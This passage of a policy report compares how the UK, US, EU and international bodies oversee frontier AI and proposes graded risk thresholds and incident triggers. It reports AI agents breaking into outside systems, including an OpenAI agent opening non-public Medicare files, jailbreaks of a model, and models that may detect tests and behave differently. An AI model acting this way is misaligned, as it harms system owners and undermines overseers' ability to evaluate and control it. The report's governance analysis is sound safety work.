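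AISI's parent department also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, has been the Prime Minister's AI adviser since August 2025. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) describes her job as helping him unlock the benefits of AI and prepare for its effects. These roles combine promotion with safety, the same conflict that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The conflict is less serious at AISI, which issues no licences and so cannot approve an unsafe product to please a minister. But AISI could still soften a report, and outsiders would find that hard to detect when the tests are secret.

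AISI's staff are close to the Prime Minister and can warn him directly, but Parliament has had more trouble reaching them. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken until that week to confirm a meeting the committee had requested in July.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would help write the requirements and a separate accreditation service would certify the firms, which is a sensible division. However, an institute charged with growing an industry may become reluctant to say that the industry's tests are poor.

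### The October plans for serious incidents

On 12 October Narayan announced plans to prepare the country for serious incidents involving AI systems that act on their own. In several cases that year, such systems had broken into outside computers. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and might use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to strengthen protection. It would also extend two trials in which AI had found more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

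Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she also pointed out that a duty to report incidents might apply only to their victims, such as power companies, and not to AI developers.

Her second criticism is more important, because near misses are the best source of data on accidents that have not happened yet. Suppose developers catch nine in ten dangerous failures before anyone outside is affected. If only victims have to report, the government will hear about one failure in ten at most. It will also learn little about why the developers' other safeguards worked, which it would need to know to judge how close those nine failures came to causing harm.

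### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who asked them to publish the four-page letter the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is about the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If people eventually drop out of that process, each system could design a stronger successor, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The directors thought this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months".

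The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their main conclusion that, on the present course, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They introduced it with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that present safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

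Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26 percent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that did almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Neither company is known to have developed a model with no human involvement.

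The directors argued that even partial automation is dangerous. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and errors they miss could affect the next generation of models. By a rough calculation, this limit may be close. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a researcher needs almost five hours to check six days of work. At the start of the year, there was less work to check, and it would have taken 24 minutes. If the amount of work doubles once more, checking it will take more than a full working day.

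The letter also gives reasons this might not happen. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow progress, and so could AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results. The directors did not know when development would speed up or by how much. Many of their figures came from the companies' own assessments. This puts AISI in a similar position to Japan's nuclear regulator, which relies on utilities' estimates of reactor risk that it cannot check rigorously.

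As a warning, the letter compares well with the swine flu memorandum of 1976, because its main conclusion includes the uncertainty, and Burnham read that conclusion out to the parliamentary committee he was addressing. His other statements that day were less careful. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The phrase "highly uncertain" also gives no probability, so one minister could take it to mean a 5 percent chance and another 50 percent. Swine flu advisers caused the same confusion by keeping their estimates to themselves.

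### The new cabinet committee

On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Its task is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". A prime minister can settle disputes between departments quickly, which is useful when the next model may arrive within weeks. But the committee again combines promoting AI with keeping it safe, and it will last only as long as the prime minister wants it to, just as the White House pandemic offices depended on their presidents.

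The government's November budget provided another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI also plans to publish voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk. Developers now decide how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own rules. Although nobody can enforce the standards, they would give outsiders something to measure the companies against.

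### The American center

AISI's American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. Its job is to assess the safety of new AI products. The administration changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Under President Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

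The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, although the United States has far more of the leading AI companies than the United Kingdom. NASA's search for asteroids already had four times the center's budget in 2014. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a struggling center. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has also served as the center's acting director since then.

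The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. This is a serious loss because the center's only power is to inform people. Government researchers who crash-test cars publish their results, so buyers can avoid a dangerous model even before a regulator acts.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that the center could gain attention, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Leung's double role in Britain shows that closeness can have this advantage. But AISI still publishes, so people outside government can see some of what it tells the Prime Minister. If the center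 reported only to the White House, Congress and the public could not tell whether it had given a warning that was ignored.

More money would not solve every problem, because the testing methods are still immature. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave. When an agent was asked to book a flight, for example, earlier tests checked only whether it booked the right one. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake on the way, such as using someone else's credit card. Testers therefore have to examine every step, which takes much longer.

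### Export controls

The strongest action any government has taken against a frontier model on safety grounds relied on a 2018 export control law rather than CAISI's own powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to require a licence to distribute Claude Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that people could "jailbreak" the model, meaning bypass its safeguards. Anthropic had to shut down Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions.

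The ban was fast and easy to reverse, which helps when officials know little about a danger. It also showed that the US government can stop a model. But companies could not have known in advance what would lead to a ban or what they would have to do to end it. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, called the ban a significant new application of the law.

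In August a group of senators asked the administration which officials judge a model's risks and decide on its release. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, lists seven possible agencies, from the National Security Agency to the White House science office. It is unclear who must act first, as with the asteroid trigger for planning on the ground, and two agencies could give a company conflicting orders.

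### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. The administration says it aims to keep the United States ahead in AI for the benefit of the American people. Trump has separately asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks.

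The choice of Clayton and Michael has some merit. They can see secret evidence about what foreign governments are doing with AI, and both work for organisations used to acting quickly. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects that their appointment treats AI safety as a matter of national security, which needs secrecy and leaves much to the president's discretion. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The appointment also raises the old problem of a double mandate, since officials whose first duty is to stay ahead of China have a reason to dismiss evidence that would slow American companies.

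The administration prefers voluntary measures for the companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that Trump called "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is not legally binding, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

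Companies do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. But the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. An agreement among competitors is also less likely to hold than any one member's promise. If each of the six companies has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word for a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all six do is only 53 percent. In practice, the first company to break the accord would tempt the others to follow.

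The role of outside auditors is unclear too. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit what those firms see and stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if the companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company cannot dismiss a government tester, but this is only partly true at present because a company can refuse to share a model with CAISSI.

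OpenAI itself has asked for more than voluntary rules. It called for more money and support for the center, and in June 2026 it proposed a federal framework that would draw on recent state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A bipartisan draft bill appeared in Congress the same week. But in September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

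### The European Commission

The European Union has the broadest formal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents.

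The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike AISI, the Commission does not depend on companies cooperating voluntarily. Its powers, unlike those behind the American export ban, come from a law written for AI, with procedures that companies can read in advance.

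A fine alone would not solve the underdeterrence problem Wiener describes, because a developer with €50 billion in yearly revenue could lose at most €1.5 billion. The power to withdraw a model therefore matters more, but it comes too late once the developer has let people download it, because nobody can recall the copies.

The AI Office also has a double role, enforcing the law while supporting European AI research and companies. Its officials belong to a Commission that wants Europe to catch up with the United States and China. Its powers were only four months old in December 2026, so it is still hard to judge how willing it is to use them. A good test will be whether it orders changes to a popular model that its own staff consider unsafe.

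The law also focuses on models that companies put on the market. According to Inc. Russia, AISI noted in its letter that developers increasingly use their strongest models inside their own labs for months before release, and may never release some of them. A model that helps build its successor could be dangerous long before any customer uses it.

### Bodies that cross borders

The UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence in a yearly report, which may inform government policy but not prescribe it. The panel does not cover military uses. A body like this can settle disputes about what the research shows, but its yearly schedule makes it badly suited to giving warnings. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold between one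 report and the next.

National institutes can work faster. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have bodies similar to AISI, and several of them test models with AISI's free software, Inspect. This lets them compare results, as the three asteroid centres did for 2024 YR4, but a fault in Inspect could distort all their results at once. Some institutes could reduce this risk by repeating the most important tests with different tools. Since few of the leading developers are based in these countries, most of the institutes depend even more than AISI does on foreign companies and the US government.

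In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Neither government can inspect the other country's AI developers, so a message from the other government may be its only early warning. The channel will work best if the two sides agree in advance what counts as an incident and how soon to report it, because neither will want to admit a failure to its main rival.

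Burnham hopes to reach a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. The compact would commit governments to keeping humans in control of AI and letting independent experts check developers. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", so the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, may not sign.

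### Who can do which job

The table compares these bodies by whether they warn, license, review research or declare emergencies. Most of them warn, but no model needs their approval before release. China's internet regulator does require companies to register public chatbots before launch, but it is mainly concerned with what the chatbots say.

The most serious gap may be in reviewing research. A university biosafety board can stop an experiment before it begins, whereas an AI company can start training a more powerful model, or let AI systems run more of its research, without asking anyone. AISI's directors were most worried about this activity.

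| Body | Watching and warning | Licensing | Reviewing research | Declaring emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Yes, for models that companies share | No | No | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Yes, for models that companies share, but it has stopped publishing | No | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | Through CAISSI | Can block a model with export controls | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Can warn the president | Only through other agencies | No | Only through the president |
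| European Commission | Yes, and can demand information | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the market | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly report | No | No | No |
| National institutes in other countries | Yes, for models they can obtain | No | No | No |
| US-China channel | Can pass on news of incidents | No | No | No |
| What nobody does | See every powerful model that companies use internally | Approve the safety of each frontier model before release | Approve risky training and experiments before they start | Declare an AI emergency under a published trigger |

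## Setting limits and triggers for advanced AI

No government has published a trigger for declaring an AI emergency. But governments and companies have set thresholds for smaller actions, such as running extra tests or reporting to a regulator. The right threshold depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Is an AI catastrophe unlikely?

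In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The median superforecaster estimates were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent. Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when FRI asked them to assume rapid progress. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the questions, and the results come from *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek report on a Bloomberg article.

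Some people who build these systems are far more worried. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The table converts these figures to yearly chances, assuming a constant chance over each period.

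| Who | Event | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.4 percent | About 1 in 3,000 |
| Median AI expert | The same | 5 percent | About 1 in 1,500 |
| Hubinger | Extinction within ten years | Over 10 percent | Over 1 in 100 |
| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70 percent | About 1 in 3 |

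On the first two estimates, an AI catastrophe is a low-probability risk, though four to seven times as likely in a given year as the impact of an asteroid over 140 metres wide. Williams's estimate is too high for the risk to count as low-probability, and the cost-loss rule would then favour stopping.

Other estimates have no end date, so they don't give the chance in any one year. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* takes both figures from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

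A broader survey by the research group AI Impacts, which also sets no date, asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in December 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

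Only a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and about half of those gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The share among all the researchers invited could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, although those who didn't reply are unlikely to be so one-sided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, the share who gave at least 10 percent varied from 38 to 51 percent depending on how the question was worded. Who answers can matter even more. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's average answer to a very similar question was 50.5 percent.

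Estimates of AI risk differed widely even within a small group that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together to discuss it. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* presents both extremes. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts one common scenario, in which an AI system creates a deadly virus. He compares making a virus to building with Lego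 without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the structure.

Khlaaf's objection is a good reason not to write "10 percent" into a law. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who calls 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", admits that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. But the objection does not show that the danger is small. People can also test many of the steps that would lead to a disaster, such as whether a model can break into a protected network.

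A government can act before the argument is settled. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $10 billion a year worldwide and removes a tenth of the risk. The safeguards would prevent about 28,000 expected deaths a year on the superforecasters' estimate, at $360,000 each. American radiation guidance implies that preventing a death is worth about $10 million, so the safeguards would still be worth buying if that estimate of the risk were 25 times too high. The same figures would not justify a permanent ban, which would also give up the benefits of AI.

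Triggers also need to cover smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how serious the harm from 24 AI risks might be. They gave substantial probability both to catastrophe and to the middle of the scale, which includes "severe" events that kill up to a million people. Triggers that respond only to a threat of extinction would miss most of what these experts expect.

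### Computing power

The simplest threshold in use is based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks, and meet the Act's duties on serious risks and incidents.

A developer can estimate how much computation training will take before it begins. By a common rule of thumb, each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the EU's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

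*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as a very imperfect guide to danger and favors using it only to choose which models to examine more closely. One reason for caution is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations will need fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations will no longer catch every model that has it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones.

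President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to notify the government before building a model above that threshold, and then report the results of safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Harm in state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the harm that developers must guard against. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

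The law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

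The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident.

California's definition specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely, whereas the American nuclear safety goals include a probability. Suppose one model has a 1-in-100 chance of killing 50 people and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance. If both risks count as "material", the two developers have the same duty to publish a plan and follow it. A definition like this can make developers explain their decisions, but it leaves them to decide how much risk is too much.

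### Company thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published thresholds for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber ability, the first of its models to reach that level. It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Crossing the highest threshold therefore limited access to some abilities but did not prevent a release. That may have been reasonable, but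 OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were good enough.

A company can also drop a limit it has set for itself. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But a promise that depends on being ahead offers the least protection when several companies are level, which is also when they are most likely to rush.

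Koessler and colleagues identify a similar problem in how companies measure risk. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help an attacker, and the attacker needs only one of them. If each company compares its release with a world where the other four models are already available, each can truthfully report that it adds no risk, even though the five companies together created all of it. A regulator can prevent this by setting one baseline for all of them.

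### From risk limits to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues want companies to start with a limit on risk, such as the maximum acceptable yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A company would then work out how each dangerous capability could lead to such an attack, and set its capability thresholds low enough to keep the risk within the limit. It would base day-to-day decisions mainly on these thresholds, because capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates.

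A risk limit uses the same unit for hacking and biological weapons, so a company can see if it is being strict about one and careless about the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has created is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it.

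The main objection is that the risk estimates are poor. There are few past incidents, and the evidence is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate experts about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single person can adjust the final figure.

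Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company that exceeded its limit might have to notify a regulator, which could veto the model's release. They also think regulators should eventually set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide what risks the public should bear.

### A worked example

Risk limits in other industries vary widely, so they give little guidance on where to start. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators' limits on the yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Some of these limits cover a single activity, such as transporting dangerous goods. The example below assumes a much looser limit for all frontier models worldwide.

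| Step | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated frequency of AI disasters with 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 1,000 years | Assumed |
| Frontier models in use | 20 | Assumed |
| Limit for each model | 1 in 20,000 a year | Calculated |
| Types of disaster, with equal shares of the limit | 5 | Assumed |
| Limit for biological attacks with one model's help | 1 in 100,000 a year | Calculated |
| Groups that try to use the model for such an attack each year | 2 | Assumed |
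| Extra chance of success that the model gives each group if it has no safeguards | 1 in 100 | Assumed |
| Chance that a successful attack kills 1,000 or more | 1 in 5 | Assumed |
| Risk without safeguards | 1 in 250 a year | Calculated |
| Largest acceptable failure rate for the safeguards | 1 in 400 attempts | Calculated |

The last figure is the most useful because a company can test it. If testers try to get past the safeguards 1,200 times and never succeed, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 400.

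A model without safeguards would meet the limit only if its help raised a group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 40,000. Confirming that would take about 120,000 trials without a success, which is impossible to do with real attempts to make weapons. The company would therefore need a cruder capability threshold, such as whether the model can correct the mistakes that usually cause beginners to fail. Any model that reached this threshold would need the safeguards.

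The test of the safeguards treats attempts as independent, but one person can publish a trick that works for everyone. Reactor engineers would recognise this weakness. If there is a 1-in-20 chance each year that such a trick circulates for the whole year, the average failure rate is at least 1 in 20, which is 20 times the limit. The company therefore also has to watch for published tricks and block them quickly.

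The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the world tolerated such a disaster only once in a million years, the safeguards could fail at most once in 400,000 attempts, and testers would need 1.2 million attempts to confirm that rate.

### Intolerable risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would work on such thresholds too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers principles for choosing them. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with safety margins to allow for errors in the estimates.

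A margin also has to cover the time it takes to respond. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every five months, a developer that needs five months to build a safeguard should set its trigger no higher than half the task length it considers dangerous. SMPAG has a similar reason to start planning space missions when the chance of an asteroid impact is still low.

Raman and colleagues also want a wider definition of intolerable risk. They argue that companies concentrate on spectacular misuse, such as biological weapons, and neglect harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination against large numbers of people or a loss of trust caused by misinformation. These harms deserve attention, but it is hard to set triggers for them because the emergency has no clear start. A limit that a regulator checks every year would suit them better.

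### Days and months

In 2025, asteroid scientists issued a formal warning about the asteroid 2024 YR4 two days after its chance of impact passed 1 percent, and UN member states received it a day later. An AI incident in 2026 took much longer to reach a government. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

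OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn what its agent had done, and then between 10 and 40 days to report it. The comparison with the asteroid is a little unfair, because astronomers were already watching 2024 YR4, while OpenAI first had to notice the incident. But a delay would have done far less harm with the asteroid, which would not have arrived for almost eight years, than with an agent that has entered one system without permission and may enter another the same day.

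A rule like California's might not have helped. Most of the incidents it covers involve death or injury, so an incident in which an agent only opens files would probably not count. The deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it gives developers no reason to look for incidents. If companies had to review their agents' activity every week and report any break-in within three days, the longest delay between a break-in and its report would be about 10 days.

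### A graded set of triggers

The table illustrates what triggers for AI might look like if governments wrote them in the same form as the asteroid rules. All its thresholds and deadlines are assumptions.

| Trigger | Who must act | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Developer | Notify the national AI institute | 30 days before training |
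| A model completes 25 percent of a secret set of dangerous tasks | Institute and developer | Repeat the tests with a second team and start building safeguards | 14 days |
| A model completes 50 percent of those tasks | Regulator | Block release and restrict use inside the company | The same day |
| An agent enters an outside system without permission | Developer | Tell the system's owner and the institute | 3 days after a weekly review |
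| A developer cannot stop a model, or the model runs on computers outside the developer's control | A named minister | Order a shutdown and alert other governments | The same day |

The first action takes almost no resources, so it can start long before anyone has evidence of danger. Because safeguards take months to build, the second starts well below the level that blocks a release. The fourth does not require damage, so it would also cover near misses. The last names one person so that nobody waits for someone else to act.

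Each restriction also needs a condition for lifting it. The regulator could lift the block on a release when the safeguards survive 1,200 attempts to get past them, as in the worked example. A shutdown could end when two independent teams confirm that no copy of the model is running outside the developer's control.

False alarms would probably be rarer than they are for asteroids. Most asteroid warnings end without an impact, but AI models keep improving, so one that completes 25 percent of the dangerous tasks will probably have a successor that completes 50 percent. The second trigger would therefore seldom lead to wasted work, although the safeguards might be needed later than expected. The larger uncertainty is whether the tasks measure real danger.

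### Comparisons with other technologies

Many proposals for governing AI draw lessons from nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works, which cover the early history of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, consists largely of software and comes mainly from private companies.

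Hatz replies that an analogy doesn't have to be close to be useful. It can supply concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid and make ambitious proposals seem less strange. It also helps to know when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For instance, many of the works conclude that an AI agency could not simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, because software is much harder to track than uranium.

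This argument supports borrowing ideas from nuclear regulation, but not its numbers. The figure of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage made sense for a reactor with a containment building and a known number of people living nearby. It gives no basis for deciding how much risk is tolerable from an AI model that anyone in the world can use.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The best precedent for governing AI depends on how it develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, international controls like those on nuclear technology may suit it. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering is a better guide. The internet is the better guide if the risks are minimal. Vermeer advises caution about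 copying how governments handled encryption.

The same system can move between these categories. While a frontier model runs only in its developer's data centres, a government can find the equipment and order a shutdown. If the developer lets people download the model, control depends much more on what users agree to do, as it does in biology.

Vermeer counts it as an unequivocal success that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some caution is needed, because by the 3/n rule, 79 years without such use rule out only yearly probabilities above about 4 percent. The limited spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence of success. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them.

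The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* summarises a 2022 chapter by Seth Baum and colleagues at the institute, which draws political lessons from asteroids, biotechnology and global warming. Policymakers learned to take asteroid impacts seriously despite an early "giggle factor". But Baum and his colleagues also found that the severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act. Success often depends on winning the support of those who stand to lose from precautions, which here means AI companies.

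### Where AI differs

AI has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Nuclear reactors had no such record in 1975 either, but engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed. AI has no parts with stable failure rates, because each new model may fail in new ways. Analysts can still count break-ins by AI agents and successful attempts to get past safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. These counts are more useful for comparing one model with the next than for calculating the chance of a catastrophe.

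AI also changes much faster than reactors do. A reactor may run for 40 years under much the same rules, whereas a test of dangerous ability can become too easy within months. A regulator could review its thresholds whenever the best model's score rises by a fixed amount, without waiting for a yearly review. Hatz notes that researchers have the same problem, because the most relevant analogy may change before they finish studying it.

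Private developers hold most of the evidence. Japan's nuclear regulator is in a similar position, since it relies on risk estimates from utilities. One solution in the literature Hatz reviews is "affirmative safety", which requires the developer to show that its activities keep risk below an agreed limit. A developer that withheld evidence would then be unable to proceed. This only works if the regulator has enough experts to find the errors in what the developer submits.

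AI systems may also behave differently when tested, a danger that Raman and colleagues chose as one of their three case studies. If a model, unlike a pump, can detect that it is being tested, the 3/n rule fails, because even a million tests without a failure would show only how the model behaves during tests.

Car regulators have faced a version of this problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models during ordinary work and to make tests resemble that work. This is harder than measuring exhaust, because a model might misbehave only when a rare opportunity arises that no tester has thought of. That difficulty is another reason to base triggers on what agents actually do, and to treat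 a good test result as weaker evidence than a bad one.

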